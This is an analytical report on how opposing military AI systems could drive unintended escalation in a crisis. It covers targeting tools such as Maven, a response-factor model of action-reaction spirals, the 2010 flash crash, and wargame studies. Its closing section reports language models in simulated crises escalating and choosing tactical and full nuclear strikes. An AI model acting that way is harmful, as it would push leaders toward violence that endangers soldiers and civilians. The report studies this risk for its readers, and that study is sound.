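# Accountability and legitimacy when opposing military AI systems interact in a crisis

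## Military AI in a crisis, and how opposing systems come to interact

A military AI system is software built on machine learning that an armed force uses to detect, assess, recommend or act. Some of these systems are weapons, but many more are programs that sort drone footage, rank possible targets or summarise intelligence for a planner. In machine learning, engineers use an algorithm to fit a model to a large number of examples, rather than writing the program's rules by hand. Often nobody can say exactly why the model gives the answer it does.

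Most public debate about military AI concerns a mistake by a single machine, such as a drone hitting the wrong vehicle, and who approved the strike. In a crisis between two states, the interaction between their systems can also cause harm. A crisis here means a confrontation short of full war in which leaders see a high risk of fighting and have little time to decide. If both sides use AI to interpret each other's actions, each side's precautions become part of the evidence that the other side's software processes. The confrontation can then escalate, growing in intensity or scope, to a point that nobody on either side chose.

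AI systems on opposing sides are interacting systems when each takes the other side's behaviour as input, directly or through the people it advises. They do not need a data link between them. For example, two navies can run interacting systems because each can see the other's ships.

### Four types of system

Surveillance and early-warning models turn sensor data into a description of what is there, such as a tank under trees or a missile leaving its silo. Ukraine uses surveillance models on a large scale. Arab News reports that Yuriy Myronenko, the country's former deputy defence minister, told the BBC that AI analysed more than 50,000 front-line video streams a month and helped to identify targets and map them. Early warning is much the same task at longer range, but there are minutes rather than hours to check the result.

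A decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations, but leaves the formal decision to a person. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguishes three functions of such systems. If six warships leave port, a descriptive system displays the ships and their course, a predictive system estimates where they are heading, and a prescriptive system proposes sending two submarines to follow them. One product may do all three. The best-known current example is the Maven Smart System, which American commanders use to find and rank targets.

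Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have spread furthest among ordinary staff. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon service that gives personnel access to commercial models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Much of that use is presumably routine paperwork. But an analyst can also ask a chatbot about a foreign ship's cargo and pass the answer up the chain of command. A general-purpose text program can then influence decisions in a crisis, even though nobody bought it for that purpose.

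Most people think first of autonomous weapons, which the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* defines as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without real-time supervision by a human operator. Automated air defences have long come close to this. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that they complete engagements without human intervention, though only in a narrow range of conditions and within limits that people set in advance. SIPRI lists current cases in which Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. However, "AI-enabled" may mean only that software steers the drone over its last stretch towards a target a person picked, which would not meet the definition. American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not forbid autonomy itself.

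This report distinguishes AI that advises from AI that acts because rules and protests have focused on autonomous weapons, while the use of AI for advice has grown faster.

### What armed forces are using in late 2026

Maven began in 2017 as a narrow experiment in using software to search drone footage, because analysts had more than they could watch. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes it as now an overlay that fuses sensor data, satellite imagery and information on troop positions, then presents a commander with options for striking a given target. The CDAO, the Pentagon office that has run the programme, describes Maven more narrowly as a platform that fuses sensor data "for real-time object detection", which would make it a surveillance model. But it is also a decision-support system and, since the addition of Anthropic's Claude, which lets users query it in plain language, a language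 model. The four types are therefore better thought of as functions than as separate machines.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has been Maven's largest test. A senior defence official told a conference that about 50,000 people used the system in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is roughly 340 a day, within the range of 300 to 500 that Newsmax cites from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By Stanley's count, Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

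These numbers are hard to interpret because they count targets that US forces hit, and "helping" can mean anything from displaying a map to choosing the building. The more specific account comes from unnamed sources. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of possible targets before the war, with exact coordinates and a ranking by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed only the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. The Pentagon has still not published its inquiry into the strike that hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war.

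It is also hard to tell from the numbers whether the war went well. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that the targeting systems do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success. This is perhaps the most relevant thing about Maven in a crisis. Its documented strength is finding targets quickly, but public accounts contain little sign that anyone uses it to predict how the other side will respond to being hit.

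American policy is to adopt military AI faster. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy built around seven projects. Among them, Agent Network is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own) for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry is to speed up AI-enabled simulation. Project Grant is to turn deterrence from static postures into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", a phrase the memorandum does not explain. The strategy calls for the newest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, and it states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" (systems that do not quite do what their users intend). Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial intelligence and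 a reconfiguration of military power*, describe a plan to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. This is good evidence of intent, but a memorandum cannot show that the tools work or that commanders have come to rely on them.

The organisation around the tools is also changing. The Pentagon intends a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), though Congress must authorise a new unified command. The CDAO has become the Super Intelligence Office. When Vincent asked in November who directed the Maven programme, Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm a name (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). This refusal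 would matter more after a mistaken recommendation than it does in peacetime.

Public knowledge of other countries' programmes is thinner, and uneven in kind:

- Israel has reportedly used several machine-learning systems in Gaza, among them Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender, which search surveillance and communications data and propose targets. Arab News gives the reported effect on output as a rise from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day.
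- Ukraine has, besides its video analysis and drones, used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. The Belfer Center credits it with a part in the liberation of Kherson.
- Russia also uses AI for data processing and target selection in that war, by Arab News' account, which supplies no detail. Its Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.
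- China has made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and related technology, an official goal of its military modernisation by 2035. The concrete case in the Belfer Center's study is academic: researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. That shows interest and competence, and leaves open what the Chinese navy has aboard its ships.

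### Three channels of interaction

Opposing systems interact most simply through sensors, because one side's actions appear in the other side's data. When ships leave port, radios go quiet and fuel trucks arrive at an airfield, the other side's model processes these as evidence of intent. The same evidence often fits defensive and offensive purposes equally well, and modern forces make this ambiguity worse. SIPRI gives the example of Russia's Iskander launcher, whose missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. A model can correctly identify a moving Iskander battery, but that doesn't show which type of warhead its missiles carry.

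Something like this already happens when people do the interpreting. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 includes drones among the aerospace attacks that may lead it to use nuclear weapons, and SIPRI links the change to Moscow's concern about drone incursions during the war in Ukraine. In that case, officials interpreted the incursions and rewrote the doctrine. The conjecture is that software could draw a comparable inference within an hour and from much less evidence.

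In the second channel, the software affects the other side only through a leader's decision. It can do so without recommending anything. SIPRI argues that the way a system presents information, including its formatting and wording, may lead a decision-maker to escalatory conclusions. SIPRI also distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. Where a ballistic missile will land is a puzzle that enough data and physics can solve. Whether a rival government means its threat is a mystery, because the data show only its outward conduct. Models do well at puzzles and poorly at mysteries, but the answers to both may look the same on screen. If one state's leader acts on such an answer, the system advising the other state's leader has a new move to interpret, and the cycle can repeat.

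There is some evidence for one side of this channel. Anonymous sources told CNN that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel after an analyst's chatbot had misidentified its cargo. The Straits Times carried CNN's report as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Nothing in the report suggests that a Chinese system was responding to the chatbot.

The remaining channel is shared error. The Belfer Center points out that states too small to build their own models can now license commercial ones, so two rivals might well use the same company's models. Larger rivals probably will not, since American forces use American models and the Xi'an researchers used a Chinese one. But companies train language models on overlapping collections of public text. If that text led models on both sides to overrate the significance of a mobilisation, for example, both governments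 would receive the same bad advice at the same time. Strictly speaking, this is a common cause of error rather than one side influencing the other. It matters because one side's calm can ordinarily correct the other's alarm, and that correction would be lost if both sides' models overstated the threat.

That is the most speculative of the three. The Belfer Center documents the licensing but offers no evidence that fielded military systems share errors. There is also reason to expect fewer shared errors outside language models, since a navy that trains a sonar classifier on its own secret recordings has little training data in common with its rival.

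There is no known, publicly confirmed case of escalation between two states' AI systems. Known military uses include heavy use by one side, as in Iran, and use by both sides in Ukraine, where the fighting was already a full war and the known uses are mostly for finding targets. It is hard to say how much to infer from the lack of confirmed escalation, because governments classify the logs that would reveal it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, but a plausible explanation of how escalation could happen does not show that it has.

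### A standoff between two states

In a hypothetical case, states A and B both keep a fleet in disputed waters, and neither government wants a war. Every morning, a model on A's side processes the previous day's satellite images, radar tracks and radio traffic, and estimates whether B is preparing an attack. It then recommends a readiness level for A's forces, which covers how many ships should be out, how far forward they should sail and how quickly they should be able to fire. A's commander approves or refuses the recommendation. B has the same arrangement, with its own model and commander. Neither side can inspect the other's software.

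Now suppose that B recalls sailors from leave for an exercise it planned months ago. A's model produces a slightly higher estimate and recommends a slightly higher level. A's commander sees little harm in caution and approves. The next morning, B's radar detects A's additional patrols, B's model takes them into account, and B's commander faces the choice that A's commander faced the day before. The two systems interact through B's sensors and through the two commanders. If the models were trained similarly, they may also share a tendency to mistake exercises for preparations.

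In the standoff, no weapon fires by itself and a person approves every step. Both states also have a model that forecasts attack, and in this respect the standoff goes beyond the public record. The Belfer Center still treats systems that predict the likelihood of military engagements as hypothetical, although a decision-support programme as ambitious as Agent Network could plausibly come to include one.

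How can readiness on both sides rise day after day when neither commander wants a fight? If A's model reports a high probability of attack, how much can A conclude about B? If that estimate is as good as such estimates get, does it make the decision legitimate, meaning that the sailors and civilians who must live with it have reason to accept it even if they disagree? And if the fleets open fire, who must explain the outcome, to whom and with what consequences, when each person in the chain approved only one modest step?

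## How escalation arises between interacting systems

The two states in the standoff can keep raising their readiness day after day because a step that looks small to the state taking it may look larger to the state watching it. Strategists described this problem long before AI. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) uses a RAND Corporation definition under which a conflict's growth counts as escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds exist mainly in people's minds, so the two states can sincerely disagree about whether anyone has escalated.

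### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a threshold, whether to gain an advantage, show resolve or avoid defeat. If A sails its fleet into the approaches to B's harbour to make B back down, A has escalated deliberately.

Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act that the side taking it did not expect the other to see as escalatory. For example, state A sends out four more patrol ships as a precaution, and state B's government takes them for the start of a blockade. Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody with the authority to order it intended, such as a missile launching because of a fault or a captain opening fire without permission.

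Software makes these categories harder to apply. Suppose A's commander orders an attack because a model has misclassified a fishing fleet as landing craft. The commander meant to attack and knew how B would see it, so the escalation is deliberate, even though it resulted from an error. If an autonomous drone sinks a ship that its operators never meant it to engage, the escalation is accidental. Johnson points out that one crisis can involve several kinds of escalation, and adds catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes conflict between two rivals, perhaps with a cyberattack that each blames on the other.

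The rising readiness in the standoff is inadvertent, because neither commander expects the other to feel threatened by it.

### Responses that amplify each other

The best-known mathematical model of such spirals comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who studied the arms race that preceded the First World War. In his equations, each side's arms grow in proportion to the other side's arms, shrink in proportion to its own (because arms cost money), and shift by a constant that represents old grievances. The arms race escalates without limit when the product of the two reaction coefficients exceeds the product of the two cost coefficients.

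A crisis is too short for budgets to matter much, so a simpler version of the model is enough. Each side's next step equals its response factor times the other side's last step. A response factor of 1.2 means a reaction 20% stronger than the step that provoked it.

Suppose A answers each move with one 0.9 times as large, and B answers with one 1.2 times as large. B opens with a step of size 100, on some scale that combines how many ships sail and how far forward they go. A answers with 90, B with 108, A with about 97, and B with about 117. Each of A's answers is smaller than the move that provoked it, so A's commander can truthfully say that A has never overreacted, even though A's steps are growing.

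They grow because one round, meaning one answer from each side, multiplies the size of the steps by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. If *a* and *b* are the two response factors, B's step after *n* rounds is

B(n) = (a × b)ⁿ × B(0).

The exchange grows if *a × b* is above 1, stays the same size if it is exactly 1, and dies away if it is below 1. When it grows, it doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(*a × b*) rounds, which is about nine rounds if *a × b* is 1.08.

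The formula does not depend on how long a round lasts. Two automated systems might complete a round in two seconds, while two headquarters that each hold a meeting might need six hours.

| A's factor | B's factor | Product | Size of the steps | At 2 seconds a round | At 6 hours a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 | Doubles in about 9 rounds | 18 seconds | 54 hours |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | Doubles in about 2 rounds | 4 seconds | 11 hours |
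| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | Halves in about 17 rounds | 34 seconds | 102 hours |

Whether the exchange grows therefore depends on the product, but people can step in only if it unfolds slowly enough. A duty officer may not find the right screen within 18 seconds, while 54 hours gives an analyst time to notice the pattern, a minister time to telephone the other capital, and both governments two nights to reconsider.

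Either state could stop the spiral alone. If B's factor is 1.2, A only has to bring its own below 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83. But A does not know B's factor, and it may fear that B will exploit a weaker response.

An exchange can be unsafe even when each move is smaller than the last, because the moves can add up. If each of B's deployments is 0.96 times the size of its previous one and every ship stays at sea, B's total approaches 25 times the size of its first deployment. The two fleets could cross somebody's threshold along the way.

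The model leaves out a great deal, including how response factors change during a crisis. A government may ignore patrols for a week and then react violently to the first death, or it may pull back once war looks likely. The values 0.9 and 1.2 are invented, and it is not obvious how to measure them for a real military. The model is useful mainly for showing that moderate behaviour on one side, or even on both, does not guarantee a moderate result.

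### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In 2011 the same loop appeared by chance on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen found two booksellers offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book, for more than a million dollars each. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he checked the prices every day and worked out both rules. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

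Each rule made commercial sense. Profnath presumably wanted to undercut the other seller slightly. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one if an order came in, so it needed to charge more than profnath. But the product of the two factors is about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Bordeebook's price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath dropped its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program lowered its own to $134.97 in response. The Register (2011) also reported the spiral.

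Like A in the standoff, profnath had a factor below 1, so it undercut its rival every day. It still helped drive the price up by millions of dollars.

This loop ran only one round a day. Starting from $100, the price would have needed about 52 days to reach $23 million, so people had weeks to intervene. They didn't, because apparently nobody at either shop was looking, and neither program contained what Eisen calls a sanity check. Extra time helps only if someone is watching and knows what a normal price looks like. In a crisis, many people are watching, but it is less clear whether they know what a normal level of readiness looks like.

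### Speed

In radar jamming, cyberattacks and missile defence, opposing military systems can exchange moves and countermoves in seconds or less. Johnson argues that the pressure to decide quickly speeds up spirals of action and reaction, and that digital technology shortens them further, leaving leaders with less time and fewer options to de-escalate.

Other moves take hours however good the software is. A ship ordered to sea has to leave harbour and reach its position. If A's model produces its estimate in one second instead of one hour, the next round of the standoff starts a little sooner, but B still cannot see A's extra patrols until they have sailed. A government that wants to know where machine speed is dangerous should therefore look at the slowest part of each round. Faster analysis may even help when the slowest part is a ship's movement, because it leaves the commander more time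 to think, but when the slowest part is a person's approval, there will be pressure to remove that person from the process.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes how that pressure could work without any change in the rules. An AI system warns a commander that tanks are crossing a border and offers several responses. The commander has only minutes to act, cannot verify the report, and picks one of the responses. Formally, the commander has made the decision, but it may be little more than a procedural step.

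### Misread signals

States can frighten each other by trying to make themselves safe. In the security dilemma, as Robert Jervis described it, many of the ways a state increases its own security reduce the security of others. Ambiguous moves, such as ships leaving port, make the dilemma worse.

In the response-factor model, overestimating the other side's moves can cause escalation even between restrained governments. Suppose A and B both intend to answer each step with one 5% smaller, a factor of 0.95. The product of their factors is about 0.90, so the steps shrink. Now suppose each side's model overestimates the other's moves by 10%. Each government still believes it is responding at 0.95, but its real factor is 0.95 × 1.1, or 1.045. The product rises to about 1.09, and the steps grow at roughly the rate they did when B was overreacting on purpose. Neither government has become more aggressive,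 and an honest account of its policy would not reveal the problem.

Gathering information to resolve the uncertainty can add to it. In crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran in 2023, experienced national security professionals wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and ships to the region to find out what the rival intended. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that they also worried the rival's automated warning systems might be unable to distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. In the standoff, an extra reconnaissance flight gives A better data, but it also adds an aircraft that B's model has to interpret.

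AI also makes possible military actions that states have not agreed how to interpret. In the 1960s the American strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from minor confrontation to all-out nuclear war. Johnson argues in a later essay for the Modern War Institute that rivals have no common understanding of where weapons with AI belong on that ladder. If B shoots down one of A's uncrewed aircraft, B may regard this as destroying equipment, while A may regard it as an armed attack. The two states can then disagree about how far the crisis has escalated, each convinced that the other escalated first.

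### Pressure to strike first

The spirals described so far grow step by step, but a crisis can also escalate suddenly if one side concludes that war is coming and that whoever attacks first will do much better.

Suppose A expects to lose 40 ships if B strikes first, 20 if A strikes first, and none if the crisis ends peacefully. If *p* is the chance that B will attack, A loses 40 × *p* ships on average by waiting and 20 by attacking. On this crude arithmetic, A does better by attacking once *p* exceeds 50%. If B then acquires missiles that would sink 80 of A's ships in a first strike, this threshold drops to 25%, although B is no more likely to attack than before.

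B's planners can make the same calculation and see that A is now closer to attacking. This gives B a reason to attack first, which A's planners can also foresee. Fear of attack can therefore make an attack more likely even when neither side initially wanted one. No government decides on war by counting ships alone, however, and these numbers leave out the political damage a surprise attack would do to the attacker and the value of the chance that waiting will bring peace.

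Johnson describes two ways in which digital technology could worsen the problem. Armed forces that depend on networks for their strength are vulnerable to attacks on them, so both sides have a reason to strike the networks early. And if conventional weapons or cyberattacks threaten the systems that control nuclear forces, a government may face a "use it or lose it" choice between firing its nuclear weapons soon and risking being unable to use them later. An attacker could force this choice unintentionally by striking a conventional headquarters that shares cables with those systems.

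### Automated commitments

A state might also automate a response on purpose, to make a threat more believable. The reasoning comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are similarly hard to believe, because carrying one out would invite destruction, but an automated system would not account for that risk unless someone programmed it to.

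The nearest historical example is the Soviet system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once the leadership switched it on, it used sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them and could not communicate with the leaders, it passed launch authority to a junior officer in a bunker. Scholars call the system semi-automated because a person was still involved.

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether automation makes threats more credible. Their peer-reviewed results are in *Delegating Destruction* (2026), which followed a preprint, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use a nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin keeps the final decision, and in the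 other AI will launch the weapon automatically once Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, people who read the automated version of the threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did. They also rated an accidental launch more likely, by over 13 points, and 20% of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of the other group. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

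In the third experiment, 117 members of the British Parliament each considered both versions. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both, so automation did not make the threat more credible to them. Yet they were about nine points less willing to cross Putin's line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

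The results suggest only that automating a threat may give a state some leverage. Respondents read a short text in which intelligence agencies had already confirmed that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to consider whether Russia was bluffing. Even in the first experiment, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported defying the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz say that states should not build such systems, because of the risk and the ethical problems.

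In the standoff, A might announce that its coastal batteries will fire automatically on any B ship that crosses a certain line. This gives B a good reason to stay back. But if a B ship loses its engine and drifts over the line, the batteries will fire, because A has removed the person who could have decided not to. If B has made a similar announcement, B's response will be automatic too. A secret commitment would be worse, since it could still kill B's sailors without deterring B from crossing.

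### The flash crash as a model for war

Writers who fear a "flash war", in which opposing military systems escalate a conflict before people can stop it, usually cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Preliminary figures from the SEC (2010), the American securities regulator, show the Dow Jones index 3.9% below the previous day's close at 2:40 pm, 9.2% below a few minutes later, and 5.0% below at 3:00 pm. The fall briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

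*Preventing a flash war* states that the Dow fell by more than 9% in five minutes, but that figure measures the whole day's fall. The sudden part was a little over five percentage points.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account, a staff report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC. Prices were already falling that day because of the debt crisis in Europe. Then one large investor, which Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures based on the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, puts their value at over $4 billion.

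The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. When too few long-term buyers turned up, the high-frequency traders began selling the contracts to each other. This rapid trading increased the volume, and the selling program responded by selling more. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts that the futures lost about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, and that traders working across markets spread the fall to shares.

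The selling program's rule thus treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, when much of the volume was the same contracts being traded back and forth. The program's own sales helped produce this misread signal, which was part of an amplifying loop.

In a 2014 revision of *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of other participants. In the version accepted for publication in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues found from records of individual transactions that the most active of these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. If military systems behaved the same way, that would be more worrying than a malfunction, because testing is less likely to catch a program that behaves as usual when the situation has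 changed than one that behaves strangely in an emergency.

The comparison with war is weaker in other respects. Thousands of participants traded shares and futures that day, and their programs could complete a deal without moving anything physical, whereas two navies have to move slow ships, which makes a military spiral harder to start. The market had also recovered most of the sudden loss by 3:00, but Schwartz and Horowitz note that nobody could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, and American markets added such circuit breakers for individual shares after the crash. No authority can order two hostile armed forces to stop, so a military spiral would be harder to end. The crash shows that ordinary automated rules can combine into an outcome that none of their owners wanted, but it is weak evidence of how likely this is between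 states or how fast it would happen.

The most detailed account of a flash war is a fictional scenario in Johnson's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. In 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. China's AI systems classify the collision as a provocation and recommend drones and missile defences. Taiwan's systems respond by automatically deploying coastal missiles. Within 48 hours there is a limited nuclear exchange.

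Johnson offers the story as an illustration, and it illustrates several mechanisms. But Johnson assumes that overwhelmed officials on both sides fail to take back control in two days, which is the step that most needs an argument. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and Johnson does not explain who would be on the other side of the nuclear exchange. Forty-eight hours is also slow by machine standards. At six hours per round, it allows eight rounds, which is enough time for governments to intervene if they want to and can see what is happening.

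### The case that AI will not cause such wars

CSIS makes the most direct argument for optimism. Crises are dangerous partly because each side knows so little about the other's strength and intentions. If AI reduces that uncertainty, it should strengthen deterrence, and CSIS criticises warnings about escalation for often ignoring this. It also argues that a model trained on past events will usually treat a new deployment as routine, since nearly all past deployments were. In the standoff, a good enough model on A's side would recognise B's recall of sailors as an exercise, so A would not raise its readiness and the loop would not start.

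CSIS tested the idea that AI is inherently escalatory by putting 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, through a simulated crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. It randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which knew how advanced the rival's AI was. In the first round, the two groups' choices did not differ statistically significantly. More than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and no player relied on military action alone.

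This evidence is limited because, with only 29 players, only a very large difference would have stood out from chance. CSIS varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but no AI system advised either side. It also scripted the rival's moves in advance so that each round would be more violent than the last. The rival therefore could not respond to the players, and an interactive spiral could neither begin nor die away. The games suggest that professionals turn to diplomacy when they have time to discuss a crisis. They do not show what happens when two systems respond to each other, which researchers have begun to study by having language models play both sides.

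Another objection is that leaders rarely slide into war by accident. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on decisions by political leaders. It also cites existing barriers: American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch.

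These barriers cover nuclear launches, but not the model that recommends how many patrol ships A should send, and the standoff involves no nuclear decision. The disagreement is also smaller than it seems, because inadvertent escalation can lead to a deliberate war. Suppose the two fleets spend ten days edging closer, and B's leader then orders an attack because war now looks certain. A historian could fairly deny that this war was an accident, since it began with a deliberate decision. But the leader was choosing in a situation that the loop had created, and might have chosen differently on the first day.

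The optimists' best evidence may be the crises that did not escalate. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command. No escalation followed, because a person assessed the machine's warning before anyone acted on it. In the model, Petrov's decision corresponds to a Soviet response factor of zero for that round.

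Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, read this record more cautiously. They argue that the superpowers avoided direct war by managing a continuously high risk, sometimes barely, and that they relied on direct communication, a shared understanding of nuclear red lines and having hours to decide. AI could shorten that time, although they allow that it might also provide better tools for managing a crisis. They say their qualitative assessment concerns the direction of the risk, not its size.

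Slow human decisions still keep incidents from becoming wars, and the mathematics does not imply that this must change. A commander who has a night to think can choose not to respond at all, even to a step of 100. The disagreement is about whether governments will keep that time for deliberation in their procedures once they believe the other side has given it up.

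## What simulated crises have shown

No real case has been confirmed, so researchers have invented crises and had language models play the leaders. Most of these studies are wargames, in which players make decisions for the sides in a simulated conflict and then face the consequences. The models often escalate, but it is harder to tell whether this comes from the model, the rules of the game or the exchange between the players.

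### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) built a game that several later studies copy or dispute. Eight "nation agents", each a language model given a short description of a country's history and aims, dealt with each other over 14 simulated days. Each day, every agent wrote private reasoning and then chose up to three actions, not counting messages, from a list of 27 that ranged from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. Another model summarised the consequences for all the agents before the next day began. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

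The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base. In each run, a single model played all eight countries. Each model played ten runs from each of three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack.

To compare the runs, the researchers scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack. Ten peace offers and one violent attack therefore add up to +8. The weights are a judgement about harm, and different weights would give different totals.

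All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days. GPT-3.5 changed most. Its average escalation score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Most of the other increases were not statistically significant. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than 50% in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted them.

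In the neutral scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one. They made up 7.1% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, the only one of the five models not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers human raters prefer.

Some of the escalation cannot have come from agents responding to each other, because the average scores were already positive after the first turn, when no agent had yet seen another's move. The later increase may reflect such responses, since all the models kept building up their armed forces. To find out, researchers would need to compare these runs with others in which seven of the countries follow a fixed script.

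Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave teams of national security experts a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and had language models simulate such teams in the same scenario. The simulated teams could be more aggressive than the experts, and they answered differently when the scenario changed. The experts and the models responded to the same events separately, so the study compares their judgement but provides little evidence of what happens when each side responds to the other's moves.

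Other researchers have since adapted Rivera's design to new questions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, uses it to study legal risk and moral harm.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each play six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with the better nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army.

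On every turn, a player assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could differ. Both players moved at the same time, so each could respond only to earlier turns.

The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne also gave each option a number, hidden from the models, such as 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1000 for an all-out attack on the enemy's capital and population. The player whose option had the higher number generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

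At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games. The models differed more in how far they went beyond signalling:

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | Full nuclear war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
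| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

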